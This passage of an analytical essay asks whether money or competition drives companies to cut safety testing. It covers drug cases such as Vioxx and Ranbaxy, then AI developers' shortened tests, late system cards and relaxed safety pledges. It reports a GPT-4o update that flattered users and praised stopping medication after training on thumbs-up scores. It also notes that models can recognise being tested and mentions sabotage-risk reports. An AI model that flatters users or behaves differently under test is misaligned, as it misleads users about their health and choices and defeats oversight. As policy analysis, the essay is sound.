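pX − I + b ≥ A,

where p is the chance of success, X is what a successful drug would be worth, I is the cost of the trial, A is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped, and b is the manager's personal stake in continuing. Shareholders would want the manager to leave out b. But someone whose job and expertise depend on one drug has a lot to lose by dropping it, and may also be too optimistic about it.

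Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of being worth $200 million, a trial costs $23.5 million, and the drug is worth nothing if the company drops it. The trial would lose $3.5 million on average. If the company has no cash, it has to ask investors to put $23.5 million into something worth $20 million, and they will refuse. If it has $10 million, it needs only $13.5 million more, which new investors could expect to get back. The trial goes ahead, and the existing shareholders bear the loss.

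Small companies' drugs were no more novel than those of established companies, and the few that reached the market sold less, at $108 million in their third year against $204 million. This suggests that small companies were not choosing riskier drugs in the hope of larger sales. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira offered another explanation, that companies get better at running trials with experience. This may well account for some of the gap between small and established companies, but it does not obviously explain why small companies with cash did worse than those without it.

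The evidence on cash is thin, since it rests on comparing one success out of 31 with seven out of 28. The companies also did not receive their cash at random. Guedj and Scharfstein suspect that many raised it when investors were enthusiastic about biotechnology, and enthusiastic investors may fund weaker drugs.

These companies were not skipping tests, and the study measured the drugs' effectiveness rather than their safety. It points to another motive, which has little to do with a shortage of money or the size of the reward. Managers may refuse to accept bad results because they have nothing else to work on, and if they have cash, they can continue without having to convince an outsider. New money for OpenAI could therefore pay for more safety staff, as the American tax holiday seems to have paid for safer workplaces, but it could also make it easier to continue with a model that tested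 badly. Google could more easily drop such a model because it has other businesses.

Money already spent can have a similar effect. Guenzel and Liu (2023), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, studied trials that ran late or cost more than planned, in some cases because exchange rates moved. Companies were more likely to advance the drugs in these trials to the next phase, even though exchange rates have no bearing on whether a drug works and an unexpected bill should make a company short of money less willing to continue. Guenzel and Liu add that patients may benefit in some ways from the extra drugs that reach the market as a result. An AI developer that has spent billions of dollars training a model might be similarly reluctant to abandon it.

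A severe shortage of money tends to stop drug projects altogether. *Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* finds that companies suspend drugs mostly in the early stages of development, when a drug's prospects are hardest for outsiders to judge and money is hardest to raise. It also describes how Marshall Edwards gave up on a cancer drug in 2009 because of financial constraints. Stopping a project is closer to the pullback pathway than to the pressure pathway, although a company that stops for lack of money may be dropping a good drug.

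### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Pressure can also affect the people who check a company's tests. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees for reviewing their applications, and the agency agreed to work faster in return. It now aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

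Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that the FDA approved many drugs just before its review deadlines. Companies were later more likely to withdraw these drugs for safety reasons or change their labels, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008).

A rushed review is one possible reason. Another is that difficult drugs take longest to review, so more of them are still undecided as the deadline approaches. But if difficulty were the only reason, drugs that the FDA kept reviewing after the deadline should have had at least as many safety problems, and they had fewer.

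FDA staff disputed the result in a letter to the same journal, pointing to errors in the data. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the errors and stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of colleagues again found more withdrawals and severe warnings among drugs approved just before a deadline. The association seems real, but its size is uncertain, and it may not be causal because drugs were not randomly assigned to fast or slow reviews.

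The FDA's deadlines did not depend on how much money the agency or the drug companies had. They suggest that a shortage of time alone can weaken a safety check, which matters for any AI developer that sets a launch date before its testers have finished.

### What Merck knew about Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Merck sold it as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs, and ran a trial called VIGOR to prove it. In the trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach and bowel damage, according to the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But 0.5% of the patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those taking naproxen, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports. With about 4,000 patients in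 each group, that is roughly 20 heart attacks against four.

Merck had these results by March 2000. It argued that naproxen protected the heart and denied that Vioxx made blood clots more likely, according to *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. v. Richard Reynolds, et al* (2023), a legal history of a lawsuit by Merck's investors. No patients in VIGOR received a placebo, so the trial could not show whether Merck was right. But for Merck to be right, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

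In April 2001 Merck had more direct evidence from two placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or early signs of it. Its pooled analysis found significantly more deaths among those taking Vioxx. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a peer-reviewed survey, says the company did not disclose this analysis to the FDA or publish it in a timely way. The evidence comes from company documents that emerged in court, which two researchers, Psaty and Kronmal, later examined.

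That September the FDA sent Merck a warning letter for minimising the VIGOR findings. The label did not warn about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002. In September 2004 another Merck trial, APPROVe, found more heart attacks and strokes than with a placebo after 18 months of treatment, and Merck withdrew the drug within the month. By then doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million patients, according to Kravitz (2006), in *Author's Reply*.

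Merck denied misleading anyone about Vioxx's risks. Its spokesman Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false" and said its marketing had been balanced and accurate. Merck also ran the trial that settled the dispute over those risks, and it withdrew Vioxx without being ordered to.

The courts never fully settled what Merck's managers believed. In 2011 the company agreed to pay $950 million to end criminal and civil cases. Its guilty plea covered only the promotion of Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*. The civil settlement covered the government's allegation that Merck's representatives had made misleading statements about heart risks to increase sales. Merck maintained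 that it had acted responsibly and in good faith. Its investors pointed to internal emails that they said showed longstanding concern about the drug's safety, according to Cooley's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Merck Case Regarding Statute of Limitations*. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the investors had not sued too late, but it did not decide whether Merck had deceived them.

### How much money was at stake?

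Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003, roughly a ninth of Merck's revenue, so each month on the market was worth about

$2.5 billion ÷ 12 ≈ $208 million.

An average Phase III trial would have cost $86 million, less than two weeks of those sales. A large trial designed to measure heart risk would have cost more, but Merck made a profit of almost $7 billion that year and could easily have paid for one. If the trial had gone badly, however, Merck stood to lose the revenue from Vioxx. Like the Boeing 737 MAX, Vioxx is a much better example of pressure from potential profit than from a shortage of money.

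Merck also agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the patients' claims. With the $950 million, that makes $5.8 billion, or about 2.3 years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate. Merck could afford the penalty, which came years after the decisions that led to it. A company expecting to pay that much would have good reason to test earlier, unless it thought the danger was unlikely or that nobody would prove it.

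### False test records at Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, one of India's largest drug companies, made generics, which are copies of medicines whose patents no longer block competitors. Generics usually have low profit margins because several companies sell the same product. In 2009 the FDA said Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib had falsified data in applications to sell drugs in the United States. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

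Part of the case concerned stability tests, which check whether a medicine keeps its strength and purity on the shelf. A company has to test samples at intervals of several months, but Ranbaxy ran some of the tests on the same day or a few days apart, and its subsidiary admitted giving the FDA false dates. The FDA said in 2009 that it had no evidence that the Ranbaxy drugs then on sale were unsafe. The case proved false records and poor manufacturing, but it did not establish how many patients, if any, were injured.

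Low margins may help explain why Ranbaxy falsified its records, because proper testing takes a larger share of a small profit. But generics companies can also profit from speed. Under American law, the first company to apply to copy a patented drug and challenge its patent can get six months without competition from other generic versions, and those months can be worth more than years of ordinary sales. Ranbaxy won this right for its copy of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, then one of the best-selling medicines in the world. It is unclear whether thin profits or the race to apply first mattered more, and many other generics companies faced both without falsifying their records.

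### What approval before sale prevents, and what it misses

Requiring approval before sale limits the harm that a company's optimism can do. The cash-rich small companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's study wasted their shareholders' money and gave trial patients drugs that mostly did not work, but they could not sell those drugs to the public just because they believed in them. The requirement also reduces the incentive to rush, because a company cannot get a drug to market sooner by skipping a trial that the FDA requires.

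The safeguard works less well when the company controls the evidence. The FDA mostly reviews data that companies produce, and in 2005 it learned of the fraud at Ranbaxy from a former executive of the company. The safeguard also depends on the FDA's willingness to use its powers over drugs already on sale. In early 2001 scientists urged it to ask for further safety trials of Vioxx, but it required only changes to the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

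Even honest trials can miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people will see

3,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.3

deaths from it on average, and there is about a 74% chance that it will see none. Harms that take years to appear are just as easy to miss. Kravitz suggested a two-year ban on advertising new drugs to the public, so that more evidence could accumulate before millions of people took them. The equivalent for AI would be to release a model to a small group first, though a few users might be enough to cause a disaster with a sufficiently dangerous one.

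Patients who need a good drug also go without it while it awaits approval. A similar approval requirement for AI would delay useful models, and regulators would have to rely on tests that are less well established than clinical trials. Unlike a tumour in a drug trial, an AI model can also recognise that it is being tested.

AI developers generally decide for themselves whether to release a model, without needing an agency's approval. Governments can intervene, as the United States did with its export restrictions on two Anthropic models. But while a drug company that ignores a poor Phase II result still has to run a Phase III trial and persuade the FDA, an AI developer can usually release a model despite a poor result in its own safety tests.

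## Have AI developers cut testing or weakened their safety commitments?

OpenAI has shortened its safety tests, Google and xAI have published test results weeks after releasing a model, and Anthropic has withdrawn a pledge to stop development if it could not make its models safe enough. In most of these cases, the company had recently raised a lot of money or was already very profitable, so competition explains these decisions better than a shortage of cash. But the two are hard to separate at a company that needs new models to keep its revenue growing.

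### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers to check a new model for dangers from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the tests and found that OpenAI was also devoting fewer resources to reducing risks, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4, released in March 2023, had six months of testing, while some testers now had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious.

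OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Four days after the report, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that OpenAI could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and needed tests that could keep up. This is reasonable, since a small update needs less checking than an entirely new model, so the average test would get shorter even if OpenAI took no more risk.

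But some of the testers were checking o3, one of the most capable models OpenAI had built. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also said it had relatively little time with o3. Testing time matters because people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

OpenAI was not short of money when the Financial Times report came out. It had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and 11 days before the report it announced a deal to raise up to $40 billion more. It had much less money in 2022, when it began testing GPT-4, and reportedly lost about $540 million that year on revenue of about $28 million. If a cash shortage had determined how long OpenAI tested its models, the tests should have become longer as it raised more money.

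OpenAI's losses had grown too, to about $5 billion in 2024, so it needed investors more than before. But it faced several serious rivals while testing o3, compared with few while testing GPT-4. The new money may even have added to the pressure, since investors who value a company at $300 billion expect its sales to grow quickly.

### Computing promised to safety researchers

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing capacity the company had already secured, spread over four years. The team's job was to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ten months later both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing capacity and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune soon reported, citing people familiar with the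 team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never given it anything close to 20%.

The promise would have become cheap to keep. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later put the company's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If the team had received a full 20% of the 2023 capacity in every year of the promise, its share in 2025 would have been

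20% × 0.2 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 2%.

OpenAI did not claim that the safety team's research had become less important. It was losing money throughout this period, which gave it a financial reason to ration computing. But advanced chips were scarce across the industry in 2023 and early 2024, so more cash would not have bought many more of them at short notice. Any chips the safety team used were unavailable for training models or serving customers. That competition for chips seems to explain the rationing better than a shortage of cash does, though OpenAI never published a full account of how it divided its chips.

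### Late and missing system cards

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card that describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. In 2023, several developers, including Google and OpenAI, promised the US government that they would report publicly on the risks of significant new models.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental. It did not publish a model card until about three weeks later, and the first version was short. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promises on transparency. Google denied the accusation.

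OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The next day it promised to continue publishing safety findings "with each frontier model release". That promise depends on how OpenAI defines a frontier model. The exemption had some basis, since GPT-4.1 was less capable than o3 at difficult reasoning, and OpenAI later published some safety results for it. OpenAI also cited its deep research tool as an example of its good record, although it had published that tool's system card about three weeks after the launch.

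xAI was slower still. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a card about six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the delay, while an adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI was reportedly burning about $1 billion a month, so it comes closest to the picture of a developer under financial strain. But it had also just raised $10 billion, and writing up tests that a company has already run costs very little.

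When a company publishes a model card late, outsiders cannot check its tests before people start using the model, though the delay does not prove that the company skipped any. Google, one of the most profitable companies in the world, was late in much the same way as xAI, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the main cause of the delays.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's framework commits it to putting safeguards in place before it releases a model that could help someone cause severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that lets it lower its requirements for a particular kind of danger if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

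OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival would raise overall risk and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Suppose 100 criminals want help with a weapon, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop 90 of them. If a rival then offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 80 of those 90 switch to it, OpenAI's safeguards stop only 10 criminals, but still cost as much to run and still block some legitimate requests.

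OpenAI set several conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival's release. It must confirm that the release has changed the risk, judge that lowering the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and announce that it is lowering them. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information that supports this claim. If two companies each had to stay more protective than the other, they could not keep undercutting each other. But both could drop almost to the level of a third company that had no safeguards. OpenAI itself also decides whether the danger has increased.

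The exception is about competition, and OpenAI did not present it as a way to save money. It would still help a company under financial pressure, because a company that keeps strict safeguards loses more sales when customers can go to a less careful rival.

The same update removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI formally tracks. Fortune (2025) reports that this made testing for political disinformation voluntary. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. This is the clearest example of a company citing a changed view of risk, or at least of which risks belong in its framework, though the change also reduced what OpenAI had to test before a launch.

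### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The framework defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026.

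Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

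Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the accompanying announcement. Its tests had been less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also thought it could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone, and cited a finding by RAND, a research institute, that nobody can yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

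Anthropic changed its view of what one company can achieve without changing its view of how dangerous AI is.

Anthropic was not short of cash either. It had announced a $30 billion funding round 12 days earlier, and by its own account the cost of its existing safeguards was reasonable. But it could not easily afford to stop releasing models, because most of its revenue comes from its newest ones. A six-month pause could put much of that revenue at risk if rivals kept improving theirs.

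Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, but only for models capable enough to speed up AI research dramatically.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of all competitors | to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All its close competitors have strong safeguards | to delay until its own are at least as good |
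| The race is close and a competitor is careless | no promise to delay, though it may choose to |

Anthropic dropped its pledge because it thought something like the last situation was likely enough to prepare for, but a binding promise would arguably matter most in that situation. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. That edition also narrowed the definition of a model that dramatically speeds up AI research, so that a model does not count if AI tools are only keeping progress from slowing down. Anthropic wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, but the change may also make the promises in the table take effect later.

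### Was it a broken promise?

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company believe it broke its commitments, and that some now doubt whether any developer's safety promises mean anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise.

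In 2023 the old policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, according to Williams and Freund. The exception was in a footnote, while Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Critics can fairly say that the company got credit for a firmer promise than it had made.

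Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change but later became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they think it is better to admit this than to keep a rule the company would not follow. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

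Anthropic changed its safety policy at an awkward time. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that level, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. It had, however, voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

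In a smaller change that followed a similar pattern, Anthropic decided in May 2025 that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need the stricter safeguards that had included this requirement. Evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic argued that few employees were capable of such a theft and that criminals were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to steal it. That may be right, but Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion because it was about to launch the model.

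Some revisions to safety commitments probably improved safety work. In 2024 Anthropic began running its full set of tests every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly.

### Did richer developers do better?

Google and Meta did not outperform the others on safety in 2025, as they should have if a shortage of money were the main reason for weak safety work. The table compares the five developers' finances with their main releases that spring and summer. The grades come from the July 2025 AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival.

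| Developer | Finances | Main release | When it published a card | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $100 billion profit in 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about three weeks later | C− |
| Meta | $62 billion profit in 2024 | Llama 4 | same day, with little on dangerous capabilities | D |
| OpenAI | about $5 billion loss in 2024 | o3 | same day | C |
| Anthropic | loss in 2024 | Claude Opus 4 | same day | C+ |
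| xAI | burning about $1 billion a month in 2025 | Grok 4 | about six weeks later | D |

Companies that were losing money received both the best grade and one of the worst, and the two most profitable companies did worse than OpenAI. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades cover governance and other matters as well as testing. Five companies are too few to show whether wealth has any effect. People who had left OpenAI partly over safety concerns founded Anthropic, and its record may owe more to them than to its finances.

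In February 2025, before OpenAI made a similar exception, Google wrote in its safety framework that it might adopt some safeguards only if other developers adopted similar ones. A year later, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Google could afford a long delay, but it took much the same position as companies that might not be able to.

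Google's advertising profits keep it from running out of cash, but it can still lose users to ChatGPT. This suggests that more money alone would not make a developer test for longer, because rich developers face the same competition.

### Testing in 2026

Developers now publish more about their tests than they did in early 2025, partly because the law requires it. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and to report their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model. The European Union has similar requirements, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet both. If Google released a frontier model in California today and published nothing about its risks for three weeks, it would probably be breaking the law. But the maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation,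 an amount OpenAI earned about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic has gone beyond this by promising a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. Each report must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. If Anthropic relies on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, it must acknowledge this, and its board must approve the report. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions in such a structured way, but they point out that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

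Developers still mostly decide what access outsiders get. OpenAI's framework provides for independent tests when the company thinks a model warrants them and testers are "available and feasible". Anthropic requires an outside review of its risk report only if a model is capable enough to speed up AI research dramatically and the public version of the report leaves out important information. None of its models met the first condition when it introduced this rule, although it was already running trial reviews. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request an outside review.

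Anthropic asks these reviewers to comment on a report within 30 days. That period is not directly comparable to the few days that OpenAI's testers had in 2025, because the reviewers do not necessarily test the model, which may already be on sale. Neither company's framework sets a minimum time for testing before a launch, and developers do not regularly publish how long their testers had. It is therefore much easier to show that developers publish more than they did in 2025 than to show that they test for longer.

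## Have AI developers loosened product rules to raise revenue?

OpenAI added advertising to ChatGPT to raise money and has since relaxed some of its advertising rules. It has not gone ahead with a plan to allow erotica, partly because it wanted to focus on business products. The main danger in both cases is ordinary harm to consumers, such as a bad purchase or an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. Military contracts and cybersecurity models could do far more damage, but there is less evidence that developers pursued them because they were short of money.

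### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman objected to advertising over incentives as well as taste. In the 2024 Harvard talk where he called ads a last resort, he said they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with the company's, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026). Unlike a company funded by subscriptions, one funded by ads has to please advertisers as well as users. He later warmed to the idea, saying there was probably "some cool ad product" that would benefit users, according to Search Engine Land.

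In January 2026, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see people's conversations, and that it would not try to maximise the time people spent in ChatGPT. It also said that ads would not appear near sensitive topics such as health and politics. On 9 February it began showing ads to American adults who used the free version or Go, a plan that costs $8 a month. It labels the ads and keeps them separate from the answers. It chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to, as it explains in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

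By August OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March and was accepting some ads for health and financial products (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). This affects which products can be advertised, and does not mean that ads now appear beside conversations about someone's illness. On 30 October OpenAI began adapting advertisers' text to suit the conversation or the user's interests, unless the advertiser opted out (Search Engine Roundtable, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enabling Creative Enhancements*). In November it deleted a statement that its partnerships did not influence which products ChatGPT recommended (AdExchanger, *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For*). The deletion removed an assurance to users, but it does not prove that partners now influence the recommendations, which OpenAI still says are not ads.

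SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026) offers some outside evidence on whether advertisers influence answers. The company, which sells marketing software, gave ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts. When ChatGPT showed an ad, it cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of cases, compared with 11.53% for Google's AI Mode, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. The low figure is reassuring, but comparing answers to the same question before and after a company started advertising would be a better test. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users cannot check for subtle favouritism themselves because they cannot see how OpenAI trains its models. Such favouritism would lead people to waste money or make worse decisions about their health and savings, but it would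 not cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI has been open about wanting revenue from ads. When Altman confirmed in January that ads were coming, he cited the cost of computing and the many users who would rather not pay, according to Storyboard18. The company was counting on ads to speed up its growth before a stock-market listing, according to *OpenAI's ad business hits US$1 billion annualized revenue run rate*, a Reuters report in The Standard. In December, with revenue behind its target, OpenAI planned to show ads more widely, and a spokesman asked about the slowdown pointed to advertising and cybersecurity (Hindustan Times). But OpenAI has not tied any particular change in its ad rules to a revenue shortfall. Timing is the only evidence for that link, and OpenAI was already accepting health and finance ads when sales were growing quickly.

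OpenAI had also postponed advertising in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. The decision to put off a new source of cash suggests that OpenAI was not desperate for money and was more worried about losing users to rivals.

The pressure to sell more ads is likely to grow. In April OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). The run rate reached $1 billion only at the end of August. It was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*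 (2026), which questions whether the pace will last. Even if ads had earned $1 billion a year from their launch until August and $3 billion a year since, the total for 2026 would be about

$1 billion × 6.7/12 + $3 billion × 4/12 ≈ $1.6 billion,

more than a third below the forecast. Ads now provide about 6% of OpenAI's run rate. If they brought in $100 billion of the $350 billion it has projected for 2030, they would provide nearly 30%, and a rule that kept ads away from lucrative topics would cost the company much more than it does today.

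### Do ads pay for free access and safety?

OpenAI defends advertising mainly on the grounds that it keeps ChatGPT free or cheap for more than a billion people. About 1.1 billion of its weekly users do not pay, so a $3 billion run rate is worth roughly

$3 billion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ $2.70

a year for each of them. OpenAI's cost of revenue must be higher now than the $7.5 billion of 2025, but ads could plausibly cover a useful part of the cost of free access.

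It is harder to show that free access depends on ads. OpenAI offered ChatGPT free without ads for more than three years because investors covered the losses. Users of the free version can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. Anthropic also offers a free version of Claude without ads, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* notes, though it has far fewer users to support. A year of ad revenue at the current rate would cover less than four weeks of OpenAI's 2026 cash burn, most of which goes to building future models rather than serving free users.

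Developers also argue that revenue supports safety work. Anthropic says that a company must stay at the frontier to do useful safety research, and that staying there takes money. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes what it spends on safety, so outsiders can't check how much of any added revenue goes to it. A company that loses money may need more revenue to do more safety work, but revenue growth wasn't enough at OpenAI, which shortened its safety tests and reportedly withheld computing it had promised to safety researchers while its revenue was growing fast.

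### Why OpenAI shelved erotica

In August 2025 Altman said that a "sexbot avatar" would have helped ChatGPT grow but that OpenAI had chosen not to build one. Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults from December. He justified this as treating adults like adults and did not mention revenue, so any link to OpenAI's losses is a guess.

The code red pushed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode into 2026, according to Shrivastava in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*, and in March OpenAI put it on hold indefinitely. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that some executives and investors had been worried about it. Investors had seen xAI face threats of legal action and bans in some regions after people used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. A vice-president who opposed OpenAI's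 plan was later fired, which the company said was for an unrelated reason. OpenAI said it delayed the feature because other work mattered more to users and getting the feature right would take longer (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*). Its software for guessing users' ages was also mistaking some adults for teenagers. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*.

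OpenAI's plan to allow erotica raised concerns about harm to consumers, chiefly children who got past the age check and adults who became emotionally dependent. The company dropped the plan as it turned towards business customers, who pay more and have little use for erotica. The need for revenue can therefore discourage a risky product as well as encourage one, if the product would embarrass the company in front of higher-paying customers.

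### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter people and endorse bad ideas. Some users reported that it praised them for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in an account published that May. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to favour those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People often like to be agreed with, and the new score weakened the influence of the one that had limited flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But it had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for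 flattery. It released the update, and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch in future.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users given the flattering version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. It also described an internal memo from that October, in which the head of ChatGPT warned of the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever faced and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. There is evidence, then, that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more often and feared its rivals, but no evidence that it released the update because it was short of cash. It had announced the deal to raise up to $40 billion shortly before the release.

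Later measurements suggest that the incentive to flatter is not peculiar to OpenAI. Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. Participants in their experiments rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave flattering replies to less than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% before. That October it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was

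0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week.

Most of them may have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure harm that ChatGPT caused. But it does mean that a small change in how the model responds can affect many vulnerable people.

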